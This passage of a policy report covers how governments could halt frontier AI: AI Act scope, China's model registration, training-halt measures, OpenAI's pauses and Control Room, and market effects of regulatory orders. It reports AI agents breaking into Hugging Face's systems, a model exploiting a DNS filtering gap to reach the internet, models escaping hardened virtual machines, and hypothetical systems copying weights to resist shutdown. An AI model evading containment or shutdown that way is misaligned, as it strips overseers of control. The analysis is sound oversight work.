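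By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly that month. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the AI Act does not cover what happened. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still used only for research or prototyping. The act's text strongly supports the lawyers' argument, because OpenAI's agents were running an unreleased model in an internal test.

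The exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that the test fits that description because it reached Hugging Face's servers. But the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not mean to let its agents out. The Commission has a better argument in its own guidelines from July 2025, under which a model's life cycle begins with its main training run and includes later work on the model, both before and after release. The duty to control risks applies throughout. If a company later put the tested model on the European market, the Commission could argue that the company's duties had covered the test as well.

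That argument would be much weaker for a model that a company never released. The Commission could still examine whether the company's safety procedures were adequate for the models it sells in Europe. The courts have not decided how far the exemption extends. If they read it broadly, the EU could not use the AI Act against a dangerous experiment until the company tried to sell the result.

### China's registration system

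China checks AI services before they reach the public. Under rules in force since 15 August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this condition broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots. The rules describe the process as filing rather than licensing, but a company cannot safely launch a chatbot until it has completed the process.

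The evidence mostly concerns what a model will say. Official guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Under the guidance, developers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of the model's answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The limit on refusing permitted questions stops developers from passing the test with a chatbot that refuses every question. These tests do little to measure whether a model can break into computer systems or resist human control.

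Registration can take months. The search company Baidu presented its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, when regulators approved the first group of services. The process has since become routine, and companies had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Regulators can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service. The company can ask for an administrative review or sue, but it has the same reasons not to challenge regulators as the platforms had between 2020 and 2022.

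The rules do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. They also regulate services rather than model weights, so they do little to stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights on a foreign website. Many of the best Chinese developers have done this, and companies around the world now use their models.

In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open-weight ones. They could do this by adding the weights of those models to the government's existing list of technologies that companies may not export without permission. In August 2020 the government added the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses, which gave it a say in whether ByteDance could sell TikTok's American business.

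The talks had not produced a general ban by early November. On 4 November the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became the strongest open-weight model in the world. Later that month Alibaba launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights. Alibaba may have expected a restriction, but it also had a commercial reason to keep the model closed, since people who cannot download it have to pay for access.

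A restriction would be most effective before a company publishes a model's weights. The Cyberspace Administration of China could tell a handful of companies to stop publishing weights, and they would probably obey within days.

### How complete the powers are

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The NSA director decides which models to cover, and a group of officials reviews them | The European Commission | The Cyberspace Administration |
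| Evidence | A classified test of cyber abilities and up to 30 days' access to the model | The developer's documents and the Commission's own evaluation | The developer's security assessment and official checks, mostly of content |
| Speed | Hours by formal letter; less than two weeks' delay for GPT-5.6 | Usually at least ten working days for the developer to respond, and probably months in all | Often months before launch |
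| Appeal | None under the executive order | The EU courts | Administrative review or a lawsuit, both unlikely |

All three systems are clearer about how to restrict a model than about how to carry out or end a shutdown. None of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, including the seven with binding requirements on stopping, fully explains how the people involved should coordinate a shutdown, what evidence they should preserve, or when the system can start again. American state laws on AI mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks.

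Powers borrowed from other laws, such as the export controls that officials used in June, also lack a standard for restoring a model. When Fable went offline, no rule specified what Anthropic had to prove to get it back, so the company and officials had to negotiate the conditions.

Perez also thinks the term "kill switch" makes the problem sound too much like engineering. He cites the case of a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. People walked past a marked stop button for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Everyone was allowed to press the button, but nobody had a duty to. AI regulators face a harder version of this problem, because the danger is less visible and stopping a system by mistake can be expensive.

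He proposes that the law require a working way to stop an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it, including the cloud services it runs on. Authorities would have emergency power to order those services to act, and regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to see the evidence. He also wants fallback plans in case a shutdown fails. The proposal would have been useful in July, when Hugging Face had to stop an attack by agents whose owner it could not identify. A power held only over the developer would have been little help until someone identified the developer.

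## Why blocking a release does not stop AI development

When a government blocks a model's release, the public can't use it, but the developer still has the weights, chips and staff. The developer can keep training a successor, and its employees can use the blocked model to help. To stop that work, officials would have to control what happens inside data centres, which is much harder than cutting off customers.

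### What keeps running after a withdrawal

The June 2026 order kept two models from Anthropic's customers and foreign staff. American staff could lawfully keep using them, and Anthropic could keep training other models. Losing a product reduces the revenue that funds training, so a long block would eventually slow a company down. A short block might help its researchers slightly, because the company could move some of the chips that had been serving customers to experiments.

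Use inside the company probably matters most. Developers use their models to write code and run experiments, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delays this use only briefly. Barnett warns that running a model able to automate AI research could produce rapid progress in training methods without any further training. Such a model could speed up development even if it were never released.

Internal use can also be dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained for long tasks and given to some of its staff. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, so the company paused access and wrote new tests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were also running in an internal test. Transformer noted that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards that might have stopped the attack, and that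 AI companies run models without guardrails internally. A ban on release would not have prevented either incident.

Companies' own safety rules also focus on release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, covers the models the company has deployed externally. The framework covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight.

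### What a government would need to stop training

To stop training, a government would need to know where the chips are, issue a legal order, distinguish training from ordinary use, and inspect data centres. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) listed 35 measures that could support a halt and rated how ready each one is. They rated 15 "high", meaning no technical obstacle remains, 12 "medium", meaning significant work is needed, and 8 "low", meaning there isn't even a working prototype. They called these ratings preliminary. The table lists the most relevant measures.

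| What the government needs | Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of where the chips are | Shipping records from manufacturers and distributors | High |
| | Moving chips into declared data centres | Medium |
| | Chips that report their own location | Low |
| A legal order that developers can apply | A limit on training compute | High |
| | A limit on what models can do | Medium |
| A way to tell training from use | Controls and measurements at the data centre | High |
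| | Monitoring by software or by the chips themselves | Low |
| Inspection | Regular visits or continuous monitoring | High |
| | AI systems that audit developers | Low |

Finding most of the chips is feasible, because few companies make them and most are in large data centres. But shipping records miss smuggled chips and may not show where a buyer moved chips after delivery. Chips that report their own location would help, but only new chips could have this feature built in from the start. Barnett adds that governments may be unwilling to reveal the chips in their own military data centres.

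The president could probably order a halt lasting days or weeks, while a longer one would need Congress. Either halt would have to define what developers must stop doing. A compute limit is the easiest to apply, because a developer can calculate a training run's compute in advance by multiplying the number of chips, the useful operations each performs per second, and the length of the run in seconds. A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a developer might discover only afterwards that its model had crossed the limit.

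The order would also have to cover post-training, which means refining a model after its main training run. Barnett and colleagues treat post-training as a separate activity that authorities may need to restrict. A limit on the size of new training runs could miss it, because a developer could make an existing model considerably more capable with much less compute.

The same data centre can train new models and run existing ones, and a government would presumably want businesses and hospitals to keep using existing models, so it matters whether officials can tell training from use. The main training run of a large model keeps thousands of chips exchanging data, whereas chips that run models for customers mostly work in smaller groups. Officials could look for this difference in a data centre's power use and internal traffic. They could also limit the speed of connections between groups of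 chips, which would hinder a large training run much more than ordinary use.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to distinguish training a model from running it for customers. The model attempts tasks many times, and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that succeed. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is the same operation as answering a customer. The high rating for controls at the data centre therefore looks optimistic, unless officials are willing to switch the chips off. Barnett accepts that monitoring methods still have to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. As a last resort, he suggests powering down the chips and letting inspectors confirm it, which would also end the useful services running on them.

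Inspectors would count chips, check the monitoring equipment for tampering, and compare the developer's records with what was running. They could work permanently inside the company, as compliance monitors do in finance. Barnett and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers, and rate espionage as ready to use. These methods need trained staff and a legal right of entry, but little new technology.

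Most of this machinery is unnecessary for a short halt at a company that wants to cooperate. OpenAI demonstrated this in September 2026.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI had already slowed its work that summer. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored these activities one by one. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold, but smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covered.

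OpenAI paused training in September after an unreleased model got around its limits on internet access. On 20 September the model was training on tasks that involved searching a stored copy of the web, and OpenAI had meant to block everything else. The model found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

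OpenAI next paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. The company said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own defences in further tests. It decided not to continue training the model involved and planned a new run instead. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* said the company was resuming frontier training with stronger defences. OpenAI had tested these defences with its strongest models, which found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had isolated from each other.

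OpenAI decided when to pause training and when to resume it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company told the public it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The pause is good evidence that a frontier developer can survive halting its most advanced training, but weaker evidence about a halt that lasts months or that the company opposes.

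In November OpenAI announced a faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Once a monitoring system or employee marks a job as stopped, the computers reject its next request for a model to generate something. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the computers reject all the requests it covers until it works again.

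This design should stop reinforcement learning quickly, because reinforcement learning needs a constant supply of model output. It would not necessarily stop pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict existing text, because pretraining does not require the model to generate anything. OpenAI could shut down a pretraining run by other means, but the 35-second figure does not apply to every kind of training.

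A government could order OpenAI to use Control Room, and its list of active jobs would give inspectors a starting point. But OpenAI's own staff operate it, so officials would still have to check that no training continued outside the system. They would also need a rule for restarting training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If the law required this, someone other than the developer could judge whether the documents were good enough.

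### How governments could lose the option

Governments may lose the ability to stop training. In August 2026 Barnett examined how this could happen, using one plan for restraint as a test case. Under the plan, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that would make the compute limit less effective. People could keep using existing models, because Barnett does not consider them catastrophically dangerous.

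He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause large-scale harm directly, help substantially to build another model that could, or do either after someone modified it. He then identifies 15 ways the plan could become much harder or impossible, and sorts them into four groups.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over chips | | Existing chips spread too widely to track; governments lose track of new production | Developers learn to defeat monitoring |
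| Weaker training limits | Training becomes more efficient; new kinds of AI need less training compute | Developers can train across many small sites; research restrictions fail | |
| Dangerous models | A company develops one; someone releases one; an autonomous model gets loose | | |
| Loss of political support | | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between major powers change | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states lack credible means of enforcement |

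The five developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy easily. Chips are physical, so a determined government could at least try to recover them. Barnett also says that eight of the other 14 developments could lead directly to someone training a catastrophically dangerous model. For example, if chips spread too widely to track, a developer could use them for an illegal training run.

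Training a model is easier to restrain than using it, mainly because training takes far more chips. Inspectors can concentrate on the largest data centres until a dangerous model exists, but after that they also have to watch any small cluster that could run it. They would need either to detect forbidden uses, such as work on biological weapons, or to confirm that each cluster runs only approved models. Ordering the developer to delete the model would not remove the need for surveillance, because nobody can yet prove that every copy is gone.

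A dangerous model that can do AI research would weaken the plan further. Barnett suggests regular interviews with leading researchers as one way to enforce limits on research, but these would achieve much less if software could do the researchers' work on a hidden cluster.

Barnett cannot say when any of these changes would become decisive, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how capable a model must be before it can do AI research alone. He therefore wants governments to prepare early by tracking chips and keeping chipmaking equipment in few countries. He would also sell fewer chips to small buyers and give them remote access instead. He describes the present burden of these measures as relatively small, but relying on remote access would make small companies depend on the large cloud providers, some of which compete with them.

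A government that halts AI development may also face more opposition as businesses come to rely on AI for daily work, even if existing models keep running. The June order affected only two models for 18 days, and customers, security experts and foreign politicians still complained.

### What efficiency does to a fixed limit

Barnett cites yearly efficiency gains of between threefold and sixtyfold, which weaken any fixed limit on compute. If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, it will need C/rᵗ operations after t years. The table applies this formula to a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations now, and converts operations into chips at an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each H100.

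| | Today | After one year at threefold progress | After one year at sixtyfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| H100s needed for a 30-day run | About 96,000 | About 32,000 | About 1,600 |
| Share of a fixed limit of 10²⁶ | 100% | 33% | 1.7% |

A fixed limit on training compute slows progress but does not stop capability from rising. Suppose the law bans every run that uses 10²⁶ operations or more, to keep developers from reaching the capability that such a run would produce today. A year later, they could reach it legally with a third or a sixtieth of that compute. A developer that came close to the limit could then train a model that would need almost 3 × 10²⁶ or 6 × 10²⁷ operations with today's methods.

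To hold it there, regulators would have to halve the limit about every seven and a half months at the low rate and every two months at the high rate. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the rules and require officials to monitor smaller clusters. The computation needed for the capability in the example would fall below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about two years at the low rate and less than seven months at the high rate. The European Commission can change the threshold and designate smaller models individually, but it would have to do so repeatedly.

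The same arithmetic weakens the case for a simpler proposal, a worldwide halt to the production of AI chips. A halt would not require anyone to distinguish training from use. Only dozens of advanced factories make such chips, and closing one is easy to verify. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a halt might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without restrictions on research. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, the existing chips could do the work of a hundred times as many in little more than four years. Decades of delay therefore seem unlikely unless that progress slows sharply.

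Progress might slow, since both ends of the range describe a period when researchers had more computing power every year to test ideas. A chip shortage would limit their experiments, and Barnett's plan would also restrict some of the research directly. He thinks governments would probably need such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. His plan is much more intrusive than a limit on large training runs, because officials would have to decide which ideas people may investigate.

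### Why nobody can recall published weights

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of a decision that no later order can undo, because the developer can't recall the downloaded copies. Even if the government prosecutes everyone it catches using the model, users it doesn't catch can still run it.

The developer also loses control over the safeguards. Anyone with the weights and some technical skill can train the model further, and may be able to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Barnett and colleagues give low readiness ratings to methods for making models resist such changes or run only on particular hardware, so a government cannot count on either method to contain a mistaken release. A rule against releasing high-risk weights gets a high readiness rating because it needs no new technology.

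The case for acting before publication is strongest for a model that could keep itself running. Barnett considers future systems that could obtain computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt when people tried to shut them down. He cites a RAND study of extreme responses, such as disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses or trying to shut down the global internet. Even these might fail, because some data centres have shielding.

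An open-weight release is irreversible but not necessarily harmful. Researchers and small companies benefit from models they can inspect and modify, and Barnett would leave existing open-weight models in use. But officials have to judge a new model's danger before release, using tests that may miss important abilities. If they wrongly block a harmless model, they can allow it later.

### Objections to Barnett's case

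Barnett's plan depends on compute remaining essential to advanced AI. If developers learn to train across many small sites, or find a method that needs far fewer chips, controlling large data centres will achieve little. A developer might also train a model below the limit and then get better results by letting it work on each problem for longer. Barnett acknowledges all three possibilities, but replies that dangerous amounts of extra running time may themselves require a large cluster, which authorities would already be monitoring. That answer is reasonable for uses of a model that need a great deal of compute, but it does not address training methods that need much less.

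The objection is therefore more serious for a long moratorium than for a short halt. Today's frontier training runs need large data centres, so a government could stop them this month, whatever researchers may discover in five years. But officials who plan to rely on compute limits for a decade are betting on the lower end of an extremely wide range.

Others reject the estimate of risk that would justify such controls. Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown, according to Condon, and wants to preserve the American lead over China. Barnett asks what governments would need if they later concluded that the danger was unacceptable. He does not try to settle whether it is, so his paper cannot persuade someone who thinks governments will never reach that conclusion. Barnett and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures would significantly expand government authority over AI, and some of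 the measures would put individual scientists under surveillance.

This objection matters more for some measures than for others. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred could still support an inventory of AI chips and mandatory incident reports, which are fairly cheap and have other uses, such as detecting smuggling and preventing cyberattacks. But they could reasonably oppose a ban on large training runs, which would immediately sacrifice medical and economic benefits to avoid a harm they consider unlikely.

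## Effects on investment and company value

When a government suddenly restrains a company, its shareholders lose money at once, and investors may become less willing to fund similar companies. Both effects are hard to measure because share prices and venture funding also respond to interest rates, wars and investment trends, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. They have done this fairly carefully for China's platform campaign, but only rough figures exist for the June 2026 order.

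### The fall in Chinese technology shares

The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks the 30 largest technology companies listed in Hong Kong, reached a record high on 17 February 2021. Thirteen months later it had fallen by 65%, and those companies had lost $2.1 trillion in value, according to Bloomberg data in The Citizen (2022). Tencent and Alibaba accounted for more than half of the loss. The table adds figures from the data company Preqin, Lau's *Beijing’s regulatory blitz drives China stocks to new lows* (2021) and ThePrint's *Beijing’s regulatory crackdown wipes over $1 trillion off Chinese tech giants*.

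| Period | Companies | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| February to July 2021 | Hang Seng Tech Index | 33%, or about $616 billion |
| February to August 2021 | Nasdaq Golden Dragon China Index (98 large Chinese companies listed in the United States) | 52% |
| February to August 2021 | CSI 300 (companies listed on mainland exchanges) | 18% |
| February 2021 to March 2022 | Hang Seng Tech Index | 65%, or $2.1 trillion |
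| November 2020 to July 2023 | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu and JD.com | 40% to 71% each, or about $1.1 trillion together |

The size of the measured loss depends heavily on the starting date. Technology shares kept rising for more than three months after regulators stopped Ant's listing in November 2020, so part of any loss measured from the February 2021 peak only reverses gains made after the campaign began.

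Companies in the mainland index operated in the same economy but were mostly outside the campaign, so they offer a crude comparison. They lost 18%, while the US-listed companies lost 52%. The campaign probably explains much of that gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the US-listed companies also risked being delisted from American exchanges.

### Event studies of the Alibaba case

An event study estimates how far a share price moved beyond what the rest of the market would predict. The researcher first works out how the share usually moves with the market, then calculates for each day around the event:

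abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual return on a day when the market is flat, and b is how strongly the share usually responds to the market. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns.

Khoo, Lai and Tian (2025), in *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga*, applied this method to the two main announcements in Alibaba's antitrust case.

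| Announcement | Effect in Hong Kong | Effect in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, 24 December 2020 | −8.6% to −18.2% | −8.3% to −13.9% |
| Fine, 10 April 2021 | Up to +7.3% | Up to +9.2% |

Alibaba's shares rose after it received the largest antitrust fine in Chinese history. Khoo and colleagues think investors had feared a worse penalty, because the law gave officials so much discretion. The fine was 4.2% of the value that Alibaba lost around the two announcements, which implies a loss of about $66 billion. Earlier research found that fines made up 16% of the lost value in the EU and 13% in the United States, so a larger part of Alibaba's loss came from something other than the fine.

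However, Alibaba owned about a third of Ant, which regulators ordered to restructure on 26 December 2020 and again on 12 April 2021, two days after each antitrust announcement. An estimate that covers several days therefore includes the effects of both the antitrust case and the Ant orders. The $66 billion is probably closer to the cost of Beijing's combined actions against the two companies than to the cost of the antitrust case alone.

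Khoo and colleagues also measured returns over the whole investigation and found an abnormal loss of 17% to 25% for Alibaba. But JD.com, a rival that the case should have helped, lost 17% to 20%, so most of the longer-term loss seems to reflect pressure on the entire sector. To isolate the effect on profits, they combined data from similar companies into a "synthetic Alibaba" that had not faced an investigation. They concluded that the case reduced Alibaba's gross profit margin by 7% to 9%. Although this hurts shareholders, a competition regulator might consider it a success, since a company that can no longer force merchants into exclusive deals should earn less.

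*Impact of Antitrust Regulations on Firm Market Value* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese and American platforms from 2010 to 2022. The start of a Chinese investigation reduced the target company's value and raised its competitors' value. When the investigation ended, the company recovered some value, while other leading platforms with similar exclusive deals lost some. EU and US actions had only minor effects on the value of American platforms. In the summary *Regulating big tech in China*, co-author Zhao attributes the difference to slower procedures and less certain outcomes in the West.

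That explanation is plausible, because investors had to react much faster to the Alibaba case than to Google's. But an event study covers only the days around an announcement, so it can easily miss a cost that builds up over years. The small effects in the American cases therefore don't prove that slow antitrust costs investors little.

### Start-ups and venture funding

One aim of the campaign was to make room for new companies. Rong, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, tested whether it did by looking at what changed after antitrust guidelines for platforms took effect on 7 February 2021. They compared 41 industries where Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan or JD.com had a large presence with 127 where none of them did. Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first, which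 removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally.

*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship* reports that monthly investments in the exposed industries fell by 22.66%, and the number of new companies by 17.37%, relative to the other industries. Early-stage funding fell most. Founders who entered the exposed industries tended to avoid business models that resembled those of the big platforms.

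"Relative to the other industries" is an important qualification. An earlier draft, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (2023), covers 19,196 start-ups and 16,984 investments in the 12 months before and after the guidelines, leaving out investments by the six platforms themselves. It gives these raw averages:

| Monthly average per industry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Investments, exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 |
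| Investments, other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 |
| New companies, exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 |
| New companies, other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 |

Investment in the exposed industries fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. These industries fell behind mainly because investment elsewhere rose by 35%. The number of new companies dropped in both groups, by about half in the exposed industries and a third in the others.

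The finding held up well in the draft's checks. The two groups had moved together before the guidelines, and randomly chosen groups of industries showed no similar effect. The result also held when the researchers removed education companies, which the tutoring directive had hit, and when they added 16 government-favoured industries that the main sample had left out.

The year after the guidelines also included the actions against Didi and the limits on games, so the estimate reflects much of the campaign and not just one document. Also, if investors moved money from the exposed industries into the others, the method counts the move twice, once as a loss and once as a gain in the comparison group. With 41 exposed industries and 127 others, this could exaggerate the loss by up to about a third. The study is good evidence that the campaign failed to attract new competitors within a year, but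 weaker evidence that it reduced total investment.

Antitrust enforcement does not always deter investors. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023) finds that after several US antitrust field offices closed in 2013, venture investors put significantly less money into start-ups in the areas those offices had covered, apparently because dominant local companies could then treat start-ups unfairly. Investors seem to have objected to China's campaign because they could not tell which business models officials would allow next.

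### Where the money went

Venture investment in China did reach a record in 2021, as Creemers said in the DigiChina forum, but estimates of its size differ. Preqin recorded $130.6 billion, about 50% more than in 2020, according to The Japan Times (2022). *China technology funding hits record high on boom in semiconductors, health care* (Feng, 2022) reported that the Beijing research firm ITjuzi, which uses broader categories, found an increase of only 6.6%, to 1.89 trillion yuan.

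Just over half of Preqin's total came in the first half of the year, before the actions against Didi and the tutoring companies. Investors panicked that summer, but The Japan Times reported that they were funding start-ups again within weeks. By then they preferred semiconductors, robotics, business software and biotechnology to consumer internet companies. Angelo Yu, who founded a self-driving vehicle company in Guiyang, said investors had doubted his expensive, slow business until Beijing acted against the internet companies.

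Investors began moving into chips before regulators stopped Ant's listing late in 2020. ITjuzi's figures show that funding for Chinese chip start-ups rose from 42.1 billion yuan in 2019 to 181 billion in 2020. Funding fell to 143.2 billion in 2021, though the number of deals rose from 339 to 501. American export bans and Chinese state support had already started the shift, and the regulatory campaign probably reinforced it by making the main alternative riskier.

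Moving capital has costs that a record total does not show. With fewer sectors considered safe, investors competed for the same companies and pushed up their prices. They joked about "PPT companies", start-ups that had raised money with only a PowerPoint presentation. Government support did not guarantee success. Tsinghua Unigroup, once the country's leading hope in semiconductors, collapsed under its debts in 2021 after years of state backing.

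The boom also ended quickly. MacroPolo's *Are China's VCs All In on Hard Tech?* (2024) examined more than 5,600 investments by China's top 40 private venture firms. The firms made 46% fewer deals in 2022 and 2023 than in the previous two years, and invested 54% less money. A larger share of the remaining investment went to manufacturing, chips and similar fields, as Beijing wanted. According to PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026), venture activity is still below its 2021 peak, while AI takes a growing share through fewer, larger deals.

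### Separating the campaign from other causes

MacroPolo blames the campaign for the decline after 2021, but its figures have no comparison group, and Chinese companies had many other problems by then.

| Other cause | When it mattered | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| US–China trade war and withdrawal of American investors | From 2018 | Lower venture funding |
| Threat of removal from US exchanges | From late 2020, most acutely in March 2022 | Part of the fall in US-listed shares |
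| Property slump | From autumn 2021 | Slower growth and lower share prices generally |
| Rising US interest rates | From early 2022 | Lower prices for fast-growing companies everywhere |
| Covid lockdowns | Mainly 2022 | Lower consumer spending and fewer deals |
| US rules against investing in some Chinese technology | Announced in August 2023, in force from January 2025 | Little before 2023, unless investors anticipated them |

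The campaign is the most likely main cause of the fall in Chinese technology shares in 2021. American technology shares rose that year, so global conditions cannot explain why Chinese ones fell so far. The evidence that the campaign caused the losses is much weaker for 2022. *China tech stocks sink to new lows* (Yu and Mookerjee, 2022) put the loss in the Hang Seng Tech Index at $1.6 trillion on 22 February. The loss reached $2.1 trillion about three weeks later. In between, Russia invaded Ukraine, the US securities regulator named the first Chinese companies that it might remove from American exchanges, and the technology centre of Shenzhen went into lockdown. About a quarter of the $2.1 trillion loss therefore occurred in a few weeks when investors had several other reasons to sell.

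By October 2022 these other causes were probably dominant. Hong Kong's main share index fell below 17,000 points for the first time in 11 years after Beijing recommitted to its zero-Covid policy. The Jakarta Post (2022) also blamed American technology restrictions and rising interest rates. Li reported in the South China Morning Post that the market had its worst month since 2008, and that a slump in property developer Longfor's shares deepened the losses.

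The withdrawal of American money may have reduced venture funding as much as the campaign did. US venture investment in China fell from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.3 billion in 2022, according to Rhodium Group figures in The China Project's *Chinese tech will lose more than money*. Chinese funds had often raised dollars from American universities and pension funds, then repaid them when a start-up listed in New York. Observers quoted in KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda* consider the separation of the American and Chinese economies the biggest cause of the decline in start-up funding.

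American measures may explain part of the fall in Chinese investment and company value. Chen, Gong and Li (2022), in *Coming to the Rescue*, found that private Chinese funds invested less in industries exposed to the trade war, while government funds did not cut back. Crippa, Kalyanpur and Newman (2025) found that US action against Tencent reduced the value of Tencent, of companies it had invested in and of businesses that relied on its platform. The same companies were under pressure from both the American and Chinese governments, and no study has cleanly separated the losses each government caused.

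### What the June 2026 order cost Anthropic

The direct cost to Anthropic was probably small. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). That implies sales of roughly $150 million a day in late June, or $2.7 billion over the 18 days of the order. Anthropic would have lost that much only if every customer had stopped paying, but its other models stayed online and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. If the two missing models would have added 10% to sales, the company lost about $270 million. If they would have added 25%, it lost less than $700 million, or under 0.1% of what investors thought the company was worth. Both percentages are guesses, but the loss looks smaller than the several billion dollars that Anthropic thought the Pentagon's measures could cost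 it.

For 18 days, customers had to use the next best model instead of Fable. This was an inconvenience for most, but more serious for companies such as Legion LegalTech, which had already built products on Fable. The order also created compliance work for customers that outlasted it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that AI developers and their customers should consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality.

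Investors worried more about what the government might do next. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that a recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion and that the company had confidentially applied for a stock-market listing earlier that month. He thought the order might make investors doubt whether Anthropic could stay at the frontier. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that in a bad case the order would cut Anthropic's valuation to about $627 billion within 90 days. FutureSearch raised that figure to about $720 billion after the government lifted the controls. Its central forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion, so it saw the order mainly as a risk of a very bad outcome.

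That did not happen. On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, 55% more than before the order, and by the end of the first day it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported.

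### Why Anthropic's recovery doesn't show that such orders are harmless

Anthropic's higher valuation shows that the order did not ruin the company, but the order may still have lowered its value. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have been worth otherwise, and its quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, which could hide a substantial loss from the order. An event study like those of Alibaba is impossible because Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in June. Its valuation is also too unstable to reveal a moderate effect. The shares fell below the offer price within a week of the listing, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to reports in Fortune.

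The order was also unusually easy to survive because it lasted less than three weeks and Anthropic had plenty of cash and other products to sell. A start-up with one model and two months of cash might have failed. If the order had lasted a year, even Anthropic would have had trouble paying for its computing power.

Other companies may have suffered too. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model and that foreign customers might look for alternatives. Two weeks later, OpenAI did delay GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic's share price would not reflect any of these effects, and one American developer could even benefit from business that another lost.

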